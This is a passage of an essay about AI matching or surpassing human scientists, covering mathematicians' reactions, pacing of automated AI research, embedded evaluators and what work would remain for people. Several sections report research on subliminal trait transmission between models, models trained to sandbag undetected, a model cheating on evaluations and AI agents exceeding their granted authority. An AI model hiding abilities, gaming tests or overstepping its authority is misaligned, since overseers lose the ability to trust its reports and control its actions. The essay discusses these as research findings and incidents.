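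According to Chip's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), Julia Stadlmann then lowered the record to 240 after spending about two years combining earlier techniques. She published at the end of August, partly because of reports that OpenAI might be working on something similar. Within three days, researchers at Axiom Math had put her ideas into their automated proof system and reached 212, which mathematicians thought was close to what she could have achieved with more time and computing power. OpenAI reached 186 with GPT-6 Astra. Song and Yue's preprint *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (2026), which the archive received on 4 September, claimed only 236. A manuscript with the same date, *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), names GPT-6 Astra as its author and Romyar Sharifi as the person who prompted it.

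Mint reports that Tao was relieved that Stadlmann had published before the problem was "contaminated", but feared for the future of his discipline. A new method usually leads to a series of easier improvements, and young mathematicians learn the method by making them. In this case, machines made several of those improvements in about a week. According to Alberto's summary of Tao's view in *Millennium Pastimes*, struggling with a problem changes the mathematician, so much of a proof's value disappears along with the struggle.

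Tao and 24 other Fields medallists broadened this complaint in the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and that a flood of machine solutions could break the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. Vamsi Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science says in The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that OpenAI's unreleased model had "solved entire research programmes" before young researchers had time to adapt.

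A shortage of experts would develop slowly. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts with 30-year careers, so about 33 retire each year and 33 newcomers replace them. If the number of newcomers halves, the field still has more than 900 experts after five years and 750 after fifteen. After thirty years it has 500, all of whom trained after the change.

The Stadlmann episode is evidence of lost credit and lost opportunities to practise, but not yet of lost skill. Stadlmann still did her two years of work and produced the idea that Axiom's system used. AI could also help more people learn. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) notes that chess engines gave far more players access to high-level preparation and produced the most international generation of top players ever. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy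 Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that a community of mathematicians can interpret a machine's work as they have interpreted very long human proofs.

Nguyen is right that a community can understand what no single member can. But the community needs new members, and they have less reason to train if a machine may finish their work first. That risk also gives researchers a reason to hide their work. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest* compares them to civilisations that stay silent because any that reveals its position may be attacked. If mathematicians stopped sharing drafts, they would lose their colleagues' criticism, which is one of the main ways they judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing.

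### When AI does the research on AI

Losing control over AI research would be more serious than losing control over botany, because scientists in every other field increasingly use AI models. If a model that helps train its successor passes on a hidden flaw, the flaw reaches every laboratory that uses the successor, including those that use it to check results.

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that models can pass on traits in ways people would not notice. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another model on those lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect depended on the two models having the same or closely matched starting points. The experiment is clear, but the researchers planted a harmless trait on purpose, so it does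 not show that any model has passed on an aim of its own during ordinary development.

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded the authority their developers had given them, in some cases affecting outside organisations. These incidents are better evidence that current controls fail than that machines want to direct research.

Automated AI research could also leave control with fewer people. Amadori and colleagues report the belief that once AI does most of the research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Whether it does depends on the exponent *p* in the growth equation used earlier. Suppose two companies follow the same path, three months apart, and the first doubling takes a year. If *p* is 1, the leader's methods are always about 1.2 times as efficient as its rival's, but if *p* is 1.5, the ratio starts near 1.2 and reaches about 2.6 after three years.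 We can't tell from present measurements whether *p* is above 1, so we don't know whether the ratio would grow. Rivals could also narrow the gap by hiring the leader's staff or copying its published methods.

### Discoveries that make mass harm easier

People can lose control over how a discovery is used once enough of them can use it. Suppose one person in a million would cause mass deaths if able to. The chance that at least one such person has the ability is about 0.1% if 1,000 people have it, and about 63% if a million do. Governments might respond by restricting whole fields of research, and ordinary scientists would then lose control as well.

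The best current evidence comes from developers' tests of their own models. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily check either judgement, because publishing the full tests could be dangerous.

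There is less evidence about beginners. A randomised laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no significant difference in how many novices completed the whole series of tasks, but models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody has published a comparable trial of the 2026 models. Besides knowledge, beginners also need equipment, materials and practical skill.

### Findings that machines withhold or distort

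A machine that chose which findings to report could steer science without giving any orders. Suppose a system distorts one answer in 1,000. If auditors check 100 answers at random, they have about a 10% chance of finding a distorted one. They would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Random checks would do much worse if the system distorted only answers that were hard to verify, such as predictions about a ten-year trial.

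*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, describes a test of whether people can detect models that hide their abilities. One team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Further training on a correct demonstration brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

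People had trained those models to underperform, so the contest is evidence about detection, not about how often models would underperform without such training. The cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to natural behaviour, but cheating to get a high score is different from concealing a discovery. There seems to be no public case of a model withholding a scientific result from the people who asked for it.

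People already withhold findings. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not disclosed which of the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve. Mathematicians who want to work where machines are weak would find a list of those problems more useful than many of the proofs.

### Slowing automated AI research

An open letter in July 2026 called for deliberate pacing of automated AI research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related case on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Slower progress would give people more time to test each model before it helped build the next one.

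The main drawback of pacing AI research is delay. If faster research would lead to medicines that save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would mean a million more deaths. Judged only by expected deaths among eight billion people, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than one in 8,000. Supporters of pacing think that threshold is easy to meet. But nobody can measure the reduction, and a delay observed only by careful developers could increase the risk by letting careless ones take the lead.

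Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei about the need for pacing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after safety problems, but as of December, no common limit on the pace of AI research is publicly known to be in force.

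### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators could give a second opinion on a model they didn't build. They could see unreleased systems and internal records, which matters when a company uses its strongest model for months before the public hears of it. The company would have to share secrets and set aside staff time, and the evaluators might become reluctant to criticise a company that could end their access.

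Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's work with Anthropic's data gives some idea of the benefits and limits. It produced an independent estimate, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic's reason for its redactions is fair, but a public body with a legal duty of confidentiality could see the redacted evidence without publishing it.

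On 29 September six technology companies, including both of these, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore the auditor's findings without breaking any law.

### Decisions reserved for people

A rule could reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to train a successor model, begin a trial on patients or release an engineered organism. This would preserve their right to refuse, but they would keep effective control only if there were few such decisions. A committee that made ten irreversible decisions a year could spend weeks on each, whereas the laboratory director with 200 plans a day to review could only skim them.

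Such a rule would slow research down, which gives companies that compete on speed a reason to object. It might also sometimes lead to worse choices. If the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues holds up, Claude's decisions about AI research are already better than people's more often than not, so anyone who always overruled it would usually make the worse choice. The rule is easier to defend where a mistake can't be undone, or where the question is what people want rather than how to get it.

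Medicine already works partly this way, since ethics committees and regulators must approve most trials of new drugs. AI research has no general equivalent. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but this requirement doesn't take effect until December 2027, and the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

### Limits on autonomous laboratories

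Tang and colleagues argue in *Risks of AI Scientists* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) that safeguarding AI agents that do science should take priority over making them autonomous. They sort the dangers by the user's intent, the scientific field and the effect on the surroundings. A harmless request can still lead to a dangerous experiment if the agent misjudges a chemical reaction. They recommend overseeing the people who use these agents, aligning the agents better, and using feedback from the environment to help agents recognise the consequences of their actions.

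A laboratory could give its robots a list of permitted materials and have separate software block anything else. People would then keep control over physical experiments even if they couldn't follow the agent's reasoning. The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 experiments a week, one of which is dangerous, and a screening program catches 99% of dangerous experiments but also flags 1% of harmless ones. A reviewer would get about 100 false alarms for each real one and might start approving flagged experiments without checking them.

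Researchers who run robots overnight would lose much of the benefit if every unusual step had to wait until morning. Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, and ordinary safety laws cover laboratories with robots like any others. No major country appears to have a specific licence for autonomous laboratories.

### Publication rules

Mathematicians mostly want AI companies to disclose more. Publishing failures along with successes would help people judge what the models can do, and publishing the prompts would help settle arguments about credit. Buckmaster wants to protect young researchers in particular. He says AI companies have an "egregious conflict of interest" because they collect unpublished ideas from customers and also compete with those customers. A rule could bar a company from working on a problem for, say, six months after a customer enters a draft about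 it. But the company would have to search private drafts to comply, and a customer could block everyone else by entering a page of vague ideas.

People may want companies to disclose less about dangerous discoveries. In 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two bird flu papers leave out details that might help someone cause a pandemic. It changed its mind the following spring, and journals then published both papers. Withholding details protects the public only if nobody else can work them out, and more people can do so as AI models improve. Withholding them also prevents other scientists from checking the work.

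By December 2026, the disclosure rules in mathematics were still voluntary. OpenAI had followed some of its advisers' recommendations but could publish or withhold the rest. More than 8,000 people had signed the medallists' declaration, which asks for urgent action but does not set out specific rules. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, declined to sign it.

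## What work would remain for human scientists

If machines pass Bostrom's threshold and greatly exceed the best scientists in virtually every field, people might still choose the questions, supervise the machines, work beside them as colleagues or interpret their results. Each of these roles has serious defenders, but some of their arguments apply better to the machines of 2026 than to machines past the threshold.

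### Choosing what matters

In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) expect people to keep the most creative part of science. They borrow the biologist Stuart Kauffman's phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that existing knowledge puts within reach, such as trying cobalt in a catalyst that works with iron. Jimenez and colleagues say machines are superb at exploring these possibilities, and concede that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers do nothing else. People would decide which possibilities matter and invent new ways of framing a problem, as Newton, Maxwell and Einstein did.

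People had decided which version of the Navier–Stokes problem was worth solving. Many experts cared less about the version that OpenAI solved, in which an outside force acts on the fluid, than about the version without one. Pagel reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have shown, with help from AI, that a flow can break down without any outside force.

In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience gives an older example where he doubts that present AI models would have known to ask the right questions. MRI scans used to keep patients in a noisy tube for up to half an hour. In the mid-2000s researchers showed that a scanner could reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than anyone had thought necessary, because images contain so much regularity. In a very simple case, if 999 of 1,000 numbers are zero, two measurements are enough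 to find the other one. The first is the sum of all the numbers, and the second is the sum after each number is multiplied by its position. If the totals are 5 and 1,535, the number is 5 and its position is 1,535 divided by 5, or 307.

He may be right about present models, but a machine past the threshold would by definition ask better questions than he does, unless asking questions is one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. The same objection applies to Jimenez and colleagues, because Einstein's example shows that a person can reframe physics but doesn't show that a machine can't. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports a rough consensus that defining concepts and choosing questions "remain human", but that judgement was about the AI of last spring.

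"What matters" can also refer to either a forecast or a preference. A machine could be better than people at forecasting which of two research programmes will produce more discoveries in 20 years. But whether a country should spend its next billion on dementia or on a telescope depends on what its people want. A machine might predict their answer, but they would still be the authority on whether the prediction was right. This part of the case for human choice is the most likely to last as machines improve. It provides little work for scientists, though, since voters, patients and ministers can say what they want without scientific training.

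### Supervising the research

People might move from doing research to supervising it. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give an economic reason to think that somebody will have to make hard choices about which hypotheses to test. They expect the cost of a new hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of testing it stays high. After inflation, the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, and one estimate puts it at $2.6 billion. Trials also need volunteers, and more personalised treatments leave fewer suitable patients for each trial.

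Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests a year, and AI gives it 100,000 ideas, of which one in 1,000 is right. If it picks ideas at random, it can expect one success every ten years, compared with five a year if a supervisor chooses them and is right one time in 20. Her judgement would therefore help the laboratory far more than another 100,000 ideas.

But a machine might choose better still. If its picks were right one time in ten, the laboratory would double its successes by letting it choose. Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents to learn to weigh the cost of an experiment against its likely benefit, and they describe a market in which agents and human researchers negotiate over money and equipment. So even if laboratories are scarce and must be rationed, a person may not be the one who rations them.

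Supervisors also need experience of doing research themselves, and Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* warns that AI may automate that work. A laboratory could reserve some projects for trainees, much as hospitals let junior surgeons operate under supervision. This would slow its research, and a rival that trained nobody would look more efficient while its older staff remained.

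### Artificial colleagues

In another future, artificial scientists take a full part in research, from hypothesis to interpretation. The best evidence that they could is Adam, a robot from the 2000s that Ross King helped build. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

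Adam studied yeast. Suppose biologists know that yeast makes a certain enzyme but not which gene is responsible. A system like Adam works roughly as follows:

1. It lists the candidate genes and gives each a probability.
2. It chooses an experiment whose result would help to separate them, such as growing strains that each lack one of the genes.
3. Robots run the experiment, with and without the substance that the enzyme helps to make.
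4. If one strain grows properly only with the substance, the system raises the probability of that strain's missing gene and chooses the next experiment.

King supports the Nobel Turing Challenge, whose goal is AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and he thinks progress is ahead of schedule. He also points out that studying nature is easier than competing with a business rival or an enemy, because nature doesn't try to deceive anyone.

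King regards people and machines as complementary for now. He thinks people are better at handling the physical world, the unwritten craft of experiments, dealing with other people, taking moral responsibility, and spotting questions that are important rather than merely tractable. Most of these are skills, so machines past the threshold would probably have them too, though good robotic hands might take longer.

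Some person or company would have to take moral responsibility for an artificial scientist's work, so the artificial scientist would be less than a full participant. A chemist who invents data can lose her job and her reputation, but no comparable penalty exists for a model that its owner can copy or delete. Artificial scientists could also outnumber people. King looks forward to thousands of them working on a single problem. If a field of 1,000 people admitted 100,000 artificial members with an equal say in peer review, people would have about 1% of the votes.

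### Interpreting a science that people no longer make

In 2000 *Nature* published Ted Chiang's *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a very short story in the form of an editorial from a future journal. Nobody has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. Artificially enhanced humans now make the discoveries and share them through a direct link between minds, which ordinary people can't use. Ordinary scientists study translations of the results and take apart the enhanced humans' inventions to see how they work.

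Boesch's Aeon essay *More-than-human science* considers a similar future in which machines take the leading role. It starts from Paul Humphreys's distinction between a "hybrid scenario", in which people hand parts of science to computers, and an "automated scenario", in which computers take over all of it. Calculation has already passed from people to computers. Mathematicians such as Katherine Johnson did the calculations for the first American space flights, and less than a decade later computers did most of them for the Moon missions. Fully automated science might address questions that no person has been motivated to ask.

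Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, wrote a gloomier story in September 2026, two months before the Riemann hypothesis was actually proved. In the story, as summarised in Revue21's *Maths et IA*, his fictional department has shrunk by 2035 to a small group that deciphers whatever AI publishes. The influencer who typed the final prompt announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and admits that he understands none of it.

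Interpreting machine results is already paid work. Terence Tao told The Observer that Anthropic pays mathematicians to formalise and write up its models' solutions, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). He objected that the company therefore chooses who writes the paper.

Understanding a result produced with AI can be easy or nearly hopeless. *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026) gives two examples that Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney takes from Alpöge's work with AI. In July, Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a system of polynomial formulas can be reversed. Mathematicians soon understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A huge advance on Hadamard matrices followed a month later, but nothing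 in it showed how anyone could have thought of it. These matrices are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

Human interpreters would be useful only if the machines' results were hard enough that most people needed help, but easy enough that some people could follow them, and if the machines explained them badly. A superintelligence would presumably teach better than any professor. If its results were beyond human understanding altogether, no interpreter could help. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said at the Stanford symposium that people may soon outsource thinking but can't outsource understanding. That is true in the sense that nobody can understand a proof for someone else, but it doesn't follow that people would be paid to understand things, since students already do so without pay.

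### Comparative advantage

An economic argument that David Ricardo made about trade between countries in 1817 applies equally well to a laboratory. It implies that people could have useful work even if machines did everything better.

| | Experiment plans per hour | Explanations per hour | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 4 | 2.5 plans |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 plan |

The machine is better than the person at both planning and explaining. But in the 15 minutes it takes to write each explanation, the machine could have made 2.5 plans, while the person gives up only one plan per explanation. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in explaining.

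Suppose the laboratory has one machine and one person, each working eight hours a day, and needs eight explanations. If the person plans all day, the machine writes the explanations in two hours and makes 60 plans in the other six. The person makes eight more plans, for a total of 68. If the person writes the explanations instead, the machine can plan all day and make 80 plans, a gain of 12.

This works because the laboratory has only eight machine hours. If it could rent more, it would no longer have to give up 2.5 plans to get an explanation from the machine, because it could pay for another 15 minutes. At $20 per machine hour, those 15 minutes cost $5, so that is what the laboratory saves when the person spends an hour explaining. She could keep the job by accepting $5 an hour, but comparative advantage doesn't ensure that she could live on it.

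Suppose a scientist costs $40 an hour and produces one explanation in that time, while a machine produces four. Hiring her makes sense only while an hour of machine time costs more than $160. If machine time also cost $40 an hour, the machine's explanations would cost $10 each and hers would cost $40. Human employment would therefore depend on machine time staying expensive, perhaps because chips or electricity were scarce, or on customers who insisted on a person.

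Stéphane Mallat, a French mathematician, is more confident about his profession. In Vanguard's *AI challenges Mathematics by solving the unsolvable* (2026), he says that farm workers displaced by tractors had to move to the cities and retrain, whereas people who know mathematics can do an enormous number of other things. But the farm workers found jobs that tractors couldn't do. Mathematicians' versatility won't help them much if the machines that replace them can do those other things too.

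### Having an answer and finding it

A patient wants a drug that works and has little reason to care who discovered it. If a machine offered a cure today and a human team expected to find one in ten years, hardly anyone would ask her to wait for the team.

Tasmin Chu, an early-career mathematician, had expected to spend years thinking quietly about her favourite question, which concerned percolation, the study of paths through random networks. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) reports that she grieved for those years when OpenAI's October release answered the question. Matt Zaremsky, who had worked for four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture in algebra, compared his group to archaeologists who were slowly uncovering a dinosaur when a company dynamited the site, handed them the bones and drove off.

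Mathematicians have repeatedly compared their work to climbing Mount Everest. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist, says that being dropped on the summit is very different from climbing it. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng doubts that the AI proof is mathematics at all. She says that a helicopter reaching the summit would be a triumph of helicopter technology but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. Her comparison suits people who wanted to work out the proof themselves, but many others only needed the result, including everyone whose theorem had assumed the hypothesis.

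Looking for an answer also produces new questions and sometimes whole new fields. The Fields medallists' declaration emphasises these by-products, and Alberto thinks experts would rather develop one proof fully than learn ten afterwards. By-products are a weaker defence of human discovery past the threshold, because a machine could ask the new questions too.

In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) calls theorems the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. People can understand a result without discovering it themselves, as almost everyone who understands relativity learned it from someone else. They could therefore keep their understanding and still lose the experience of discovery.

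Mathematicians might also keep some of the experience of proving theorems. Cédric Villani, another Fields medallist, compares mathematics to the detective series *Columbo*, in which the path matters more than the conclusion. Viewers usually know the murderer from the start and watch to see how Columbo proves it. A student can likewise enjoy proving a 2,000-year-old theorem. But Tao remarked that one can't unhear a spoiler, and a mathematician who avoided all machine results to enjoy finding her own would soon be unable to read her colleagues' papers.

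### What chess suggests

People still play chess, nearly three decades after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Chess.com has more than 200 million members. Spectators would rather watch Magnus Carlsen than the chess engine Stockfish, and tournaments forbid players from using engines. This is good evidence that people keep valuing a difficult activity after machines surpass them at it. Nestor Guillen, a mathematician at New York University, expects the same of problem solving, which he compares to dancing and writing poetry.

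Scientists have much less reason than chess players to expect their work to survive machines that outperform them. Nobody outside a chess game needs the winning move, so players can refuse an engine's help without harming anyone. But a hospital that refused a drug discovered by a machine, in order to preserve human discovery, would let patients die. Chess players can also always start a new game, whereas only one person or machine can be the first to prove a theorem. Perhaps several hundred people make a living from chess tournaments, while the world employs roughly nine million researchers.

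Many more chess players make a living from teaching and entertaining than from prizes, and the same might become true of scientists. The mathematician Hannah Fry worries that pure mathematics could become a pursuit for "recreational joy" and asks how anyone would then justify funding a university department. Teaching is part of the answer, as long as students still want to learn. Mathematicians could continue cheaply with pencil and paper, but amateur particle physicists would need someone to fund a collider.

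### The Royal Society meeting

On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president that the pace of AI development was an emergency. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* reports that the letter later had almost 200 signatories. After OpenAI's October release, Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford convened the London meeting at which the audience applauded an attack on AI companies. More than 300 people came, and Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* reports that over 750 more attended online. Green opened by saying that a golden age was possible but "much of what we value is under threat".

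Keating also spoke of a golden age, provided that companies disclose their results fully enough for mathematicians to check and learn from them. He has wondered whether mathematics will become like particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to interpret results. Interpreting mathematics on that scale would give people plenty of work at first.

Martin Bridson of the Clay Institute compared AI with particle physics. At CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, a research board with scientific advisers decides who gets access. Bridson asked why private companies should decide who may use the strongest AI models. He accepted that some findings should stay secret, such as a way to break the encryption that protects online commerce. In the long term, he feared that people would be unable to understand research without paying for a chatbot.

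A board like CERN's would help interpreters, because someone trying to understand a proof learns more if she can question the model that found it. But CERN's member states pay for the collider, and no such group owns the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that will give some researchers access. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London pointed out that no institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said open models are not good enough to be a substitute. According to Infobae, the meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for further talks with the companies.

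Mathematicians disagree just as much about the size of their future profession. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 of them at a congress in July. Many were optimistic, at least about the near future, and expected AI to complement their work. The interviews came before the Navier–Stokes result and the October release, so some of the optimists may have changed their minds. In October, François Charles of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris was still "not at all pessimistic" about the science, though he worried about how people would enter the profession. He thought mathematicians should become more ambitious.

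Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, told the same interviewer that AI would very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians do. He was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In August Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk there called "The End of Mathematics". He saw a chance that human expertise in the subject would be "totally lost", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September Timothy Gowers was undecided about whether it was all over, according to Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*.

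Duminil-Copin wept in October when OpenAI's release solved many of the problems he was working on. He has since compared himself to someone who has lost a house and can build another just as beautiful, and he sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time explaining their subject to other scientists, teachers and the public. Guillen worries less about the machines than about the companies' talk of replacing mathematicians, which he suspects is meant to raise their valuations. He fears that mathematicians who believe it will leave just when people need them to understand and check what AI produces.
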